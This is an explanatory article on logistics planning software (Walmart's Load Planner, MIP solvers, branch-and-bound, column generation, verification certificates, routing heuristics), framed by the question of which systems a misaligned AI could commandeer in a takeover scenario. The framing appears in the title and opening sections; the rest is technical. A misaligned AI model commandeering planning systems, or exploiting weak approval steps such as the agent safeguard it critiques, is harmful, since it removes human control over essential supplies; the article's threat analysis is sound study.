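# Solvers, learned models and AI agents in logistics planning, and which of them a misaligned AI could use

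## How software decides what goods move where

Logistics planning is deciding which goods to hold, where to hold them, how many to order, and which vehicles take them to whom and when. Companies now do much of it with planning systems, software that turns orders, stock, vehicles and costs into a plan for moving or holding goods. Some of these systems search for the best plan that meets written conditions, some follow fixed rules, and some predict from past data. A recent kind consists of language models that read messages and act on them. A big retailer runs several kinds at once. *Optimizing Walmart's Supply Chain from Strategy to Execution* (Mehrotra, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes Walmart's American network, which has 117 distribution centers and more than 4,700 stores. The company plans the truck routes for its groceries anew every day.

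Arguments for worrying about AI takeover, a future in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, often depend on what systems an AI would find already in place. If software already decides where food goes, an AI would not have to build that software itself. Supply-chain failures matter whatever one makes of this argument. *SCOPE* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper written with the Chinese retailer JD.com, notes that they threaten public health and the availability of essential goods.

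A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. When people discuss how useful planning systems would be to such an AI, they tend to confuse three claims: that automated planning is already control by AI, that a general-purpose AI could imitate planning systems, and that a misaligned AI could commandeer them. An AI that imitates a planning system reproduces what the system does, but that doesn't mean anyone will follow the AI's plans instead of the system's. An AI that commandeers a planning system makes it serve the AI's own aim while others continue to carry out the system's plans.

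### A distributor's day

An imaginary grocery distributor has one warehouse, a fleet of trucks and a few dozen stores to supply. Its day begins with a forecast of how many cases of yogurt each store will sell before the next delivery. The forecast uses sales records from the tills, figures from earlier years, planned promotions and the holiday calendar.

A learned model, which is a program whose behavior comes from fitting it to data, can produce the demand forecast. *Optimization and supervised learning for decision making* (Mor, Orsenigo and Speranza) describes the usual procedure, in which an algorithm receives past cases with known outcomes, finds the relationship between a case's features and its outcome, and applies that relationship to new cases. People also make forecasts. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers in most large supermarket chains pull the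 sales data weekly or monthly and estimate demand in spreadsheets or basic dashboards. It calls decisions in these chains "predominantly manual", but it also proposes software to take over the work, which is a reason to treat that description with some caution. Either way, the forecast goes to the purchasing staff, often by email, before any goods move.

Purchasing staff then decide how many cases to buy and from which supplier. They need the forecast, the current stock, the supplier's lead time (the days between order and arrival) and its minimum order. Suppose the stores will take 400 cases before new stock can arrive, and the warehouse holds 250. The shortfall is 150, but the supplier's minimum order is 200, so the distributor orders 200. A rule engine can do this without help. It applies fixed if-then rules or formulas that people wrote, such as "when stock falls below 300 cases, order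 200", and doesn't learn or search.

In the chains that Bandara and colleagues describe, staff work out the quantity by hand and a manager approves the order, which then has to reach the supplier. *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025) describes a typical set of connections. The company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, its central record of orders, stock and accounts, is linked to the supplier by email, programming interface or electronic data interchange (a standard format for business documents that computers exchange). A warehouse management system records the goods when they arrive.

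Coordinators at the distribution center also divide the stock among the stores, weighing each store's stock and demand against incoming goods and available vehicles. This produces a list of deliveries, which one system can pass to another without human involvement. In SAP's software, for example, the ERP system automatically sends the delivery document to the transport system, which converts it into a requirement to move goods.

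Walmart's Load Planner, the routing and loading system that Mehrotra and colleagues built, follows more than 50 rules when deciding which pallets go into which trailer, and where. A refrigerated 53-foot trailer typically has two movable walls that divide it into up to three compartments at different temperatures. Each axle has a weight limit. Pallets for different stores cannot share a stack, and ice cream cannot share one with bananas. Frozen pallets cannot go at the tail of the trailer.

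Each of these rules is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. The objective is the quantity used to compare acceptable plans, such as total cost, which the software tries to minimize or maximize. People specify both before the software runs, and if they change the objective, the same program can produce a different plan from the same orders.

The order of stops must fit the hours when each store receives goods and the federal rules that allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel and require a 30-minute break. It also depends on the loading, since pallets for a later stop can block the ones that must come off first. Load Planner therefore plans routes and loading together. It builds a set of routes, tests within milliseconds whether a truck on each route could carry its pallets under all the rules, and keeps improving the routes for up to 15 minutes per distribution center.

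One kind of program that could do this is a solver, a general program that searches for the best plan once someone has stated the objective and constraints mathematically. In an interview with Hinkel (2024), in *3 Questions*, the MIT logistics researcher Matthias Winkenbach explained that a solver keeps finding cheaper routes until its user stops it or it can prove that no better route exists. The proof may take far too long. The average delivery vehicle in an American city makes about 120 stops, by Winkenbach's figure, and 120 stops can be visited in roughly 7 × 10^198 different sequences. So companies mostly use heuristics, search procedures that find good plans quickly without proving that they are the best. Load Planner consists largely of heuristics but also includes some mixed-integer programs, which are optimization problems with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some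 decisions must be whole numbers.

Before trucks leave, staff at a transport command center review Load Planner's routes and change them if, for example, a road is closed. Warehouse staff review the loading plans, revise them if necessary, and then follow them to pick and load the goods. Simple rules outside Load Planner, rather than optimization, set the order in which workers collect cases to build a pallet. Walmart calculates that the system eliminated 108,000 truck routes and saved $91.5 million in its 2023 fiscal year.

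Now suppose the distributor has one load more than its own trucks can carry. It must decide which outside trucking company, or carrier, to book and at what rate. *When Tendering Loads, Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (Caplice, 2025) describes the standard method. The distributor collects bids in advance for each route it expects to need. The winner becomes the primary carrier, and the losing bidders become backups in a fixed order, on a list called a routing guide. When a load needs a carrier, a transportation management system (TMS) offers it to the primary carrier and, if that carrier refuses, to each backup in turn. In IBM's *Example of Processing Route Guide Rules in a Tender*, the offers begin when the shipment reaches a preset time.

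Software that offers a shipment to each carrier on a list in turn is another rule engine, and it can be expensive. Carriers can refuse, and in MIT research that Caplice cites, the median rate rises from 8 percent above the primary carrier's for the first backup to 35 percent above it for the tenth. Caplice would prefer that shippers ask for new quotes after the first refusal, though he is also chief scientist at DAT, a freight exchange, and so has an interest in that alternative. Working down the list is crude, but it has immediate effect. Kuebix's *Waterfall Tendering* describes a product that books the shipment automatically as soon as a carrier accepts.

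At eleven in the morning, one of the distributor's trucks breaks down with half its pallets aboard. Someone has to decide whether to send another truck, which stores it should visit first, and which deliveries to give up for the day. The decision depends on where the truck is, what goods are still on it, which vehicles are free, and how many hours their drivers may still legally drive. Bandara and colleagues write that in chains that plan by hand, staff learn of such problems from a colleague or an odd figure in a report, then resolve them by email and phone across several departments. The revised plan may come too late for the day's dispatch.

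Software can do part of this. One module of Load Planner works out a new sequence of stops when the set of pallets changes, and another finds places for the remaining pallets in a half-loaded trailer. Staff and software have also divided the work in larger disruptions. When a hurricane in Florida forced Walmart to close 252 facilities in September 2022, staff drew up a new assignment of stores to distribution centers. They then used a simulation built around Load Planner to check that the plan would work and to reroute the deliveries. Mehrotra and colleagues say the process took hours rather than days.

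One weakness of conventional optimization, according to Winkenbach, is that the program has to solve the whole problem again when the facts change. He is training a model that might propose the next-best route almost immediately. Such a model is a learned policy because it chooses an action rather than only forecasting a number.

A breakdown also generates a lot of text, such as the driver's message, the garage's estimate and complaints from stores. A rule engine or a solver can't use this text until someone enters the facts in the right fields, but a language-model agent can use it directly. Such an agent is a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, that can plan several steps, call tools such as a stock database or a route solver, and act in other systems. Bandara and colleagues propose six such agents for a supermarket chain. One watches for late suppliers, spoiling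 stock and disrupted dispatches, and sends the manager an alert with a recommended remedy.

Several programs each plan part of this day. Liang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as "a demand forecaster here, a route solver there", with each department optimizing its own part. But the parts affect one another. If the distributor supplies a store every third day instead of daily, it spends less on trucks, but more stock sits waiting and the store is more likely to lose sales. A popular product can be a poor choice if it takes up too much space in the trailer.

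### Predicting, choosing and acting

Walmart now sells its routing and loading software to other businesses and advertises it as "AI-powered" (Walmart 2024). The core that Mehrotra and colleagues describe is a search under rules that people wrote, using methods they chose by testing them on historical data. *Optimizing Walmart’s Outbound Supply Chain from Strategy to Execution*, a summary by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes this core as heuristics and mixed-integer programs and does not mention AI.

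Neither description is wrong, because "AI" has no settled boundary. In Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain*, Thomas O'Connor of the research firm Gartner asks, "What kind of AI are people talking about?", which is the right response to most talk on the subject. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", as quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*. That definition covers both a demand forecast and a dispatch order. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were supposed to clarify the boundary, and they exclude "systems for improving mathematical optimization", according to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an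 AI system*. But the law firm's examples are linear and logistic regression, which are statistical methods, so it is far from obvious that the exclusion covers a program that routes trucks. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties adds in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the same guidelines allow an AI system's objective to be the optimization of a cost function.

It is more useful to classify a program by what it does than by its label. A program may predict a quantity, choose a plan, or have write authority, which is permission to change orders, bookings or plans that others then carry out. A program that is good at one of these roles can't necessarily perform the others.

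A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse choice of route, as in a toy example that Mor and colleagues adapt from earlier work. Two roads lead from A to B, and their true costs are 4 and 5. A forecast of 5 and 4 is off by only 1 on each road, but a truck routed by it takes the more expensive road. A forecast of 2 and 7 is off by 2 on each road, but a truck routed by it takes the cheaper one. The first forecast has a mean squared error of 1 and the second has 4, so the first is more accurate by the standard measure. A company that buys the more accurate forecaster may therefore get worse routes.

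Mor and colleagues note that a company can implement an optimizer's plan directly or use it only to support a decision. In the example of the distributor's day, the simpler program has more authority to act. Load Planner runs an elaborate search, but staff then review its plans. The TMS works down a list of carriers, which a clerk could do on paper, yet it can commit the company to a booking without anyone checking.

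Companies can change how much authority the software has without changing how it chooses. IBM's transport software can automatically offer a load to one carrier at a time, or it can offer the load to many at once and let the shipper choose among those that respond. Oracle's *Understanding Routes* describes a system in which a user can pick the carrier and mode of transport or let the software pick them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, divides work into acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and implementing it, and each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic.

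A language-model agent can fill all three roles at once, so it is most important to ask about each role separately when the system uses agents. Bandara and colleagues have one agent forecast demand and another choose quantities and suppliers, and they promise that no supplier order goes through without a manager's explicit approval. But as they describe it, the purchasing agent sends each order to the manager and to the agent that contacts suppliers at the same time. The safeguard therefore works only if the supplier-facing agent holds the order until the manager answers. If it does not, the agents have write authority despite the promised approval step.

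## Mixed-integer programming solvers and what they prove

Of the programs in the distributor's day, only a solver can prove that no better plan exists. The proof applies to a problem that somebody has written in mathematical form, usually as a mixed-integer program (MIP). Pauphilet and Wu (2026), in *PaNGEA*, give the general form:

$$\min_{x}\; c^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b,\quad \ell \le x \le u,\quad x_j \in \mathbb{Z}\ \text{for}\ j \in I.$$

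Here $x$ is the list of decisions. One entry might be 1 if a certain truck goes out and 0 if it stays in the yard. The list $c$ gives the cost of each decision, so the objective $c^{\top}x$ is the total cost. Each row of $Ax \le b$ is a constraint, such as a truck's weight limit. The lists $\ell$ and $u$ give the lowest and highest values each decision may take, and $I$ marks the decisions that must be whole numbers. A company that wants to maximize profit can minimize negative profit.

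The whole-number requirement makes these problems hard. Without it, a MIP becomes a linear program, and solvers can handle enormous linear programs. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) mentions one with more than 200 million variables that takes about an hour and a half to solve.

Dropping the requirement that certain quantities be whole numbers gives the problem's linear relaxation. Its solution may send 0.8 of a truck, which is unusable as a plan, but its value still limits how good a usable plan can be. The best whole-number plan can't beat that value, because the relaxation also allows every whole-number plan.

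### Loading one truck

A truck carries 10 tonnes, and three consignments are waiting. Consignment A weighs 6 tonnes and earns €66, B weighs 5 tonnes and earns €50, and C weighs 5 tonnes and earns €45. Each travels whole or not at all. As a MIP, with a 1 for every consignment loaded, the problem is

$$\max\; 66x_A + 50x_B + 45x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C \le 10,\quad x_A, x_B, x_C \in \{0,1\}.$$

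A dispatcher in a hurry might load by value per tonne, starting with A at €11, ahead of B at €10 and C at €9. But A leaves only 4 tonnes of room and neither of the others fits, so the truck earns €66. B and C together would have filled it exactly and earned €95.

If the dispatcher could cut consignments into pieces, loading by value per tonne would be the right method. The truck would take all of A and four fifths of B, worth 66 + 40 = €106. This is the relaxation's answer, so no real load can earn more than €106. Suppose that a heuristic inside the solver has already found the load of B and C, worth €95. The optimality gap is the difference between the proven limit and the value of the best plan found, divided by that value. Here it is (106 − 95) / 95, or 11.6 percent. The company now knows that a better load could earn at most €11 more, but not yet whether one exists.

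The solver closes the gap with branch-and-bound. It picks a decision that came out fractional, here B, and splits the problem in two, one part with B on the truck and one with B left behind. It then solves the relaxation of each part and splits that part again unless no load fits, the relaxation's answer is already in whole numbers, or the part's limit is no better than the best load found so far.

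| Part of the problem | Limit from the relaxation | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | €106 (A and 4/5 of B) | splits on B |
| B loaded | €105 (B and 5/6 of A) | splits on A |
| B and A loaded | none, since they weigh 11 tonnes | closes it |
| B loaded, A left behind | €95 (B and C) | closes it, whole numbers |
| B left behind | €102 (A and 4/5 of C) | splits on C |
| B and C left behind | €66 (A) | closes it, below €95 |
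| B left behind, C loaded | €100 (C and 5/6 of A) | splits on A |
| B left behind, C and A loaded | none, since they weigh 11 tonnes | closes it |
| B and A left behind, C loaded | €45 (C) | closes it, below €95 |

The limit for the whole problem is the highest limit among the parts still open. It falls from €106 to €105, €102, €100 and finally €95, which is the value of the load of B and C. This proves that the load, which the heuristic found at the start, is optimal.

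For three consignments, this takes more work than listing every possible load, because the table has nine rows and there are only eight loads. The method is useful on bigger problems. If a solver closes a part in which 40 consignments are still undecided, it deals with about a trillion possible loads in one calculation.

Cutting planes can shorten the search. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the relaxation's fractional answer does not. A and B together are too heavy, so $x_A + x_B \le 1$, whereas the relaxation had 1 + 0.8. For the same reason $x_A + x_C \le 1$. Multiply the first of these by 50 and the second by 45, and add them:

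$$95x_A + 50x_B + 45x_C \le 95.$$

The load's value, $66x_A + 50x_B + 45x_C$, can't exceed the left-hand side, so no load earns more than €95. The two cuts prove this without the table. Modern solvers mix cutting and branching. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), commercial solver code became almost ten times as fast in the release that introduced cutting planes and some supporting features.

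### Building routes and shifts one column at a time

A planner could write a routing problem with one decision for every leg that a truck might drive, such as store 8 to store 14. It often works better to let each decision stand for a whole route. Let $\lambda_r$ be 1 if the company runs route $r$, let $c_r$ be that route's cost, and let $a_{ir}$ be 1 if the route visits store $i$. The problem is then to pick the cheapest set of routes that visits every store once:

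$$\min \sum_r c_r\lambda_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r a_{ir}\lambda_r = 1\ \text{for every store}\ i,\quad \lambda_r \in \{0,1\}.$$

Each route is one column of this problem, and there are far too many to write down. With 50 stores and ten stops per truck, a planner could choose one truck's stops in more than 10 billion ways.

Column generation leaves out nearly all possible routes. The solver starts with a few routes and solves the relaxation, which gives a solution and a price $\pi_i$ for each store, roughly the current cost of serving it. A second program, the pricing program, then searches for a route that costs less than the combined prices of its stores, so that $c_r - \sum_i a_{ir}\pi_i < 0$. If it finds one, the solver adds the route as a new column and solves the relaxation again. Once no such route exists, the relaxation has the same optimal value as it would with all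 the billions of possible routes included.

Suppose there are three stores, P, Q and R, and each truck holds goods for two. A separate trip to any store costs €100. A joint trip costs €140 for P and Q, €130 for Q and R, and €170 for P and R. The solver starts with the three separate trips, which cost €300, and each store's price is €100. Every joint trip costs less than €200, the combined price of its two stores, so the pricing program adds all three. The solution to the relaxation now uses half of each joint trip, which serves every store exactly once for €220. The new prices are €90 for P, €50 for Q and €80 for R, and no route costs less than the combined price of the stores on it, so no plan can cost less than €220.

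A truck can't make half a trip, so the solver still has to branch, for example on whether P and Q share a truck. The best plan costs €240 if they do and €230 if they don't, so the optimum is the €230 plan, which sends one truck to Q and R and another to P. Combining column generation with branching is called branch-and-price, and *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, highlights it as particularly effective for problems with special structure.

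Crew schedules have the same form. Each column is a shift that one driver could legally work, and each row is a trip that somebody has to drive. The pricing program builds only shifts that respect the 11-hour driving limit and the 30-minute break, so the main problem can choose among them without modeling the labor rules. The lower bound on total cost is valid only if the pricing program has ruled out every other shift that could reduce that cost. A heuristic search can miss such a shift, so finding none doesn't establish the bound.

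### How much faster solvers have become

Koch and colleagues ran the best solvers from around 2001 and the best from 2020 on the same modern computer. On MIPs that both generations could solve within a day, the newer solvers were about 50 times faster. Computers also became about 20 times faster over the period, so the combined speedup was about 1,000-fold, which would cut a fifteen-minute run to less than a second.

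More importantly, the new solvers can solve problems that the old ones couldn't. MIPLIB 2017, a standard public test set, has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could solve in a full day. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean) for those 149.

Other papers give much larger figures. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold gain from software alone between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a doubling every 13 months for 21 years, or a nearly 700,000-fold gain. These figures mostly cover an earlier period, but they may also depend on how their compilers counted problems that old solvers never finished. Koch and colleagues show that they could get a "speed-up" of anything from 37 to 8,125 from the same set of runs by changing the time limit and the penalty for an unsolved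 problem. The 50-fold figure avoids this effect because it leaves out unsolved problems.

More recent gains look smaller. Koch and colleagues' 50-fold gain works out to 22 percent a year. *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports that version 13.0 of Gurobi's solver is only 8.2 percent faster than version 12.0 on MIPs overall, and 15.9 percent faster on hard ones. These are the vendor's figures for its own test models, so a given customer's gain could be quite different.

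The mathematician Hans Mittelmann independently runs the best-known public benchmarks of these solvers. In his *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, each solver had two hours per problem on the MIPLIB 2017 set. The commercial solver COPT solved 218 of the 240 problems, while the free solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 157 and 128. The results do not include the three big commercial solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress. According to his *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, all three have been missing since 2018, after Gurobi advertised aggressively with his results and its two rivals reacted.

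### What graphics processors have added

Until recently, solvers ran on ordinary processors. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI models. GPUs are fast at doing the same arithmetic on large, full tables of numbers, but a solver's tables are mostly zeros. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that GPUs would help. Branch-and-bound moves from one linear program to a nearly identical one, and the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, can start from the previous answer and finish in a few steps.

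Blin and colleagues, some of whom work for the GPU maker NVIDIA, get around this by solving many linear programs at once. Their main target is strong branching, a careful way to choose which decision to split on. For every fractional decision, it solves two linear programs, one with the value rounded up and one with it rounded down, and compares the results. So 200 fractional decisions require 400 linear programs, identical except for one number each. Solvers usually guess to avoid this work, but on a GPU they may not need to, because in one test the central matrix calculation took no longer for 512 programs than for 32.

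GPUs also help to find good plans early. *GPU-Accelerated Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming* (Çördük, Sielski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports feasible plans for 221 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, though with an objective gap of 22 percent. Pauphilet and Wu tested their own GPU heuristic on 283 problems and found useful but modest gains. They measured the gap integral, which is the gap between the best plan found so far and the best known plan, added up over the whole run. Moving the search to a GPU reduced it by 8 to 18 percent, and searching several parts of the problem in parallel reduced it by a further 12 to 19 percent.

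Fewer results concern proofs. *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (2026) reports that a GPU branch-and-bound solver ran 16 to 84 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK on problems that all three finished. But the problems came from regression and investment portfolios, not logistics, and Gurobi was fastest or tied on the smaller artificial portfolios. Pauphilet and Wu still describe a general branch-and-bound solver built for GPUs as something for the future.

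Gurobi added a GPU method for some large linear programs in version 13.0. NVIDIA advertises its own solver, cuOpt, as "orders of magnitude faster" than solvers on ordinary processors, and extends the claim to MIPs and routing. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports a narrower claim, that GPUs solve relaxations faster and find better early plans. These gains shorten the time to a proof but don't change how long a proof can take in the worst case.

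### Why large problems end without a proof

MIPs are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all of them, and most experts doubt that one exists. Each further level of splitting can double the number of open parts. Whether the number grows this quickly for a given problem depends largely on how close the relaxation's optimal value is to the true optimum.

Some common features of logistics, such as fixed costs per truck, keep the relaxation's cost far below the true minimum. Suppose a truck holds 30 pallets and costs €300 to send, and only three pallets need to go. In the relaxation, a tenth of a truck can go for €30. The real cost is €300, and the solver has to close the gap by branching on one truck after another.

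If ten trucks are interchangeable, any plan that uses all ten has 3,628,800 versions that differ only in which truck drives which route. Solvers have routines to detect such symmetry, but when these fail, the search may have to rule out the same bad plan repeatedly, in different versions.

So a typical long run finds a good plan early and then spends hours on the limit, as in the truck example. Longer runs and faster machines help less than one might expect. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old solvers between two hours and a day. Most problems were either solved sooner or not solved at all. Several problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when they wrote, despite much effort. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a page of results from November 2025, shows that even using the best listed solver for each problem would have solved only 93 percent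 of the MIPLIB 2017 set. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark drawn from research papers, Gurobi left about half of the large instances unproven after an hour.

A dispatcher usually can't wait an hour, so the company stops the solver early and takes the best plan it has found, along with the gap. The gap limits how much a better plan could save, and a heuristic alone gives no such limit. If a weekly plan costs €1 million and the solver has proved that no plan costs less than €970,000, no other plan can save more than €30,000.

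### What the proof covers

The solver has proved only that B and C are the best load for this objective, these constraints and these data. If C actually weighs 5.3 tonnes, the load is illegal. The solver would also return B and C if together they put too much weight on the rear axle, because the model has no axle constraint. If A belongs to a customer who will leave after one more missed delivery, €66 was the wrong value for it. The proof would be just as rigorous if someone had falsified the value of a consignment.

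Mor and colleagues use delivery routes to illustrate how a plan can be optimal in the model but unsatisfactory on the road. The simplest routing model treats the travel time between two addresses as fixed, although it varies during the day. Somebody who knows the streets has to spot what is wrong with the plan and change the model. Mor and colleagues stress that this revision is manual, whereas a learned model can retrain on new data without human help.

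Optimization can make bad data more harmful. A solver that maximizes value tends to use all the available capacity, because unused room is often wasted money. B and C together fill the truck to its exact weight limit, so if either weight is understated, the truck will be overloaded. Loading only A is less valuable but leaves 4 tonnes to spare, so the same error would not overload the truck.

### Checking a plan without the solver

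A clerk can verify the load of B and C in a few seconds by checking that 5 + 5 is no more than 10 and that 50 + 45 is 95. A checker does the same for bigger plans, putting the plan's numbers into each constraint to see whether it holds. It doesn't search, so the effort grows with the length of the written problem and not with the number of possible plans. The MIPLIB 2017 problems have up to 43 million nonzero coefficients, and a check needs about one multiplication for each, so an ordinary computer can finish it in well under a second.

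The checking program can also be short, and someone who has never seen the solver can write it. This matters because solvers make mistakes. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) notes that the leading ones easily run to several hundred thousand lines of code, mostly calculate with rounded numbers, and occasionally return wrong answers. It suggests checking, at a minimum, that a plan is feasible and has the objective value the solver reported. To be fully independent, the check also needs its own source of data. If it reads the weight of C from the same database as the solver, it will repeat any error in that weight, which a weighbridge would catch.

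A feasibility check also doesn't show how good a plan is. The load of A alone passes, although it is worth €29 less than the best load. Confirming that a plan is optimal requires the reasoning behind the limit as well, and Cheung and colleagues designed a file format for recording it. A certificate in this format lists statements that each follow from earlier ones by a simple rule, such as adding up multiples of constraints, rounding, or merging the two sides of a split.

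The certificate for the truck problem would be short. Adding one sixth of the weight constraint to one sixth of $x_B \le 1$, and dropping C, whose contribution can't be negative, gives $x_A + x_B \le 11/6$. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1, which is the first cut given above. Exchanging B and C gives the second cut, and the two cuts together give the limit of €95. A reader can check each line without knowing how a solver found it.

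Writing certificates for large problems takes a lot of time and storage, but checking them is fairly quick. Cheung and colleagues tested a version of SCIP that calculates with exact fractions. On 39 easier problems, solving and writing the certificate took 48 seconds on average and checking it took 11.5. On 13 numerically difficult problems, the averages were 41 and 5 seconds. The version that wrote certificates finished only 39 of the 57 problems in the easier set, compared with 54 for the version that didn't, partly because some certificates exceeded a 10-gigabyte limit. For some MIPs, a short certificate may not exist.

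Most solvers don't readily expose the steps that a certificate needs, so companies that want to check optimality typically run a second solver and compare the results. Even with a certificate, they would still have to trust the software that checks it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes a forged certificate that breaks the format's rules, which the reference checker supplied by Cheung and colleagues accepted as valid.

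## Routing heuristics and rule engines

Most companies plan their truck routes with heuristics instead of waiting for a proof that the routes are optimal, as Walmart does with Load Planner and UPS does with ORION, a route planner for delivery drivers. For smaller decisions, such as how many cases of yogurt to reorder, companies often apply a fixed rule instead of searching.

### The vehicle routing problem

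The textbook version of route planning is called the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), as in *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (Vidal, 2020). It has a depot, a fleet of identical trucks, and customers who each want a known quantity of goods. Every route starts and ends at the depot, exactly one truck visits each customer, and no truck carries more than its capacity. The goal is to minimize the total distance driven. Other versions add delivery hours, several depots, or pickups on the way back.

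There are 13 ways to route trucks to three customers. One truck can visit all three in six orders, two trucks can share them in six ways, and three trucks can visit one each. With ten customers there are 58,941,091 plans, and with 20 there are about 3.3 × 10^20. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 10,000 years to check all the plans for 20 customers. Leaving out overloaded trucks and reversed routes would shrink these numbers, but adding a few more customers would cancel the reduction.

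Routing is hard for solvers too, even though they don't list plans one by one. A MIP with a decision for every leg that a truck might drive also needs constraints that connect each truck's stops to the depot. Without them, the cheapest plan could contain loops of customers that no truck reaches. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard formulation with such constraints for every possible group of customers, and 50 customers form about 10^15 groups. Solvers add these constraints only as needed, and column generation can avoid them by working with whole routes, but exact methods still run out of time. In *PyVRP*, Wouda, Lan and Kool (2024) describe VRPSolver as the state of the art among exact routing programs and say that it doesn't scale beyond a few hundred customers.

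### Building a plan from savings

Clarke and Wright published the best-known simple heuristic in 1964. It starts with a separate trip to every customer and asks how much distance each possible merger would save. Suppose customer A is 10 km from the depot, customer B is 12 km from it, and they are 5 km apart. Two separate trips cost 20 + 24 = 44 km. One trip to both costs 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 km, a saving of 17. In general, with the depot as 0 and $c_{ij}$ as the distance between $i$ and $j$, the saving is

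$$s_{ij} = c_{0i} + c_{0j} - c_{ij}.$$

The program calculates the saving for every pair of customers and sorts the pairs from the largest saving to the smallest. It then goes down the list and joins two routes whenever the pair's customers are at the ends of different routes and one truck can carry both loads.

Now add customer C, 9 km from the depot, and D, 11 km from it, and let each truck hold goods for two customers.

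| Pair | Distance apart | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 km | 17 km |
| A and C | 3 km | 16 km |
| B and D | 8 km | 15 km |
| B and C | 8 km | 13 km |
| A and D | 13 km | 8 km |
| C and D | 16 km | 4 km |

Four separate trips would total 84 km. The savings method first joins A and B, which saves 17 km but fills their truck. It then has to join C and D, which saves only 4 km, so the routes total 63 km. Pairing A with C and B with D would have brought the total down to 53 km. The method misses this plan because it makes the merger with the largest saving first and never undoes it.

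Ba and colleagues distinguish construction heuristics, which build a plan once, from improvement heuristics, which revise complete plans. Good routing software uses both.

### Improving a plan

Local search starts with a complete plan and tries small changes. It might move a customer to another position, swap two customers, reverse part of a route, or swap the tails of two routes. It keeps any change that shortens the plan and stops when no change helps. In the example, a single swap of B and C turns the 63 km plan into the 53 km plan.

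Large problems allow too many changes for the program to try them all. Vidal's open-source program, HGS-CVRP, mostly tries changes that involve a customer and one of its 20 nearest neighbors. For 1,000 customers, that leaves about 20,000 pairs to try instead of about a million.

Vidal also found a fast way to test a more flexible exchange, in which two customers on different routes switch trucks and each takes the best position on its new route. Trying every position for every pair would take too long. But he proved that the best position is either the departing customer's old place or one of the three that would have added the least distance before that customer left. A departure removes only two of the old positions, so at least one of those three remains. The program can therefore find the three positions for each customer and route in advance, then reuse them.

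Local search can stop at a plan that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. If the program could only move one customer at a time, it would have no legal move from the 63 km plan, because both trucks are full. One remedy is to allow overloading during the search but add a penalty to the plan's distance. If the penalty for a third customer on a truck is 10 km, moving C onto the truck with A and B gives 51 km plus the penalty, or 61 km. This is less than 63 km, so the program accepts the move. Moving B onto D's truck then ends the overload and gives 53 km.

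Ruin-and-recreate, also known as large neighborhood search, makes bigger changes. It removes several customers at once and puts them back one by one where they add the least distance. Taking B and C out of the 63 km plan leaves a 20 km trip to A and a 22 km trip to D. Putting C with A adds the least distance, 2 km. A's truck is now full, so B goes with D, which adds 9 km, and the plan again comes to 53 km. On real problems, a program may do this many thousands of times, with different customers each time. It may sometimes keep a slightly longer plan, because otherwise it would tend to return to the one it started from.

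Hybrid genetic search works on a whole collection of plans. In Vidal's version, it goes as follows.

1. The program creates 100 random plans and improves each by local search.
2. It picks two parents from the collection. For each, it draws two plans at random and keeps the fitter one, where fitness combines a short distance with being unlike the other plans.
3. It writes each parent as one long sequence of customers, ignoring which truck visits whom. The child takes a random stretch from one parent, say customers 3, 4 and 5, and then the missing customers in the order in which the other parent visits them.
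4. A separate routine finds the cheapest way to cut the child's sequence into truck routes.
5. Local search improves the child, with penalties for overloaded trucks. If a truck is still overloaded, the program makes a second attempt half the time, with penalties ten times as high.
6. The child joins the collection. The program keeps legal and illegal plans in two separate groups, and when either group reaches 65 plans, it removes duplicates and the least fit until 25 remain.

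The program repeats everything after the first step until its time runs out, then returns the best legal plan it found. Local search takes most of that time. In PyVRP, a related program, Wouda and colleagues found that it took 80 to 90 percent of the running time. Recombination gives local search new starting points that already contain good pieces of two plans. Without the reward for diversity, local search would soon fill the collection with near copies of the same plan.

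### What the open-source programs implement

LKH-3, a program by Keld Helsgaun that is free for academics to use, turns a routing problem with many trucks into a single round trip, with penalties for broken constraints. It then applies the Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun heuristic, a powerful local search for round trips. Google's OR-Tools is a general optimization toolkit. Its routing part uses constraint programming, in which users state conditions and the software rules out values that would violate them. Vidal tested OR-Tools with guided local search, the option its documentation recommends. When small changes no longer improve the plan, this method penalizes some of the plan's features so that the search moves on to other plans.

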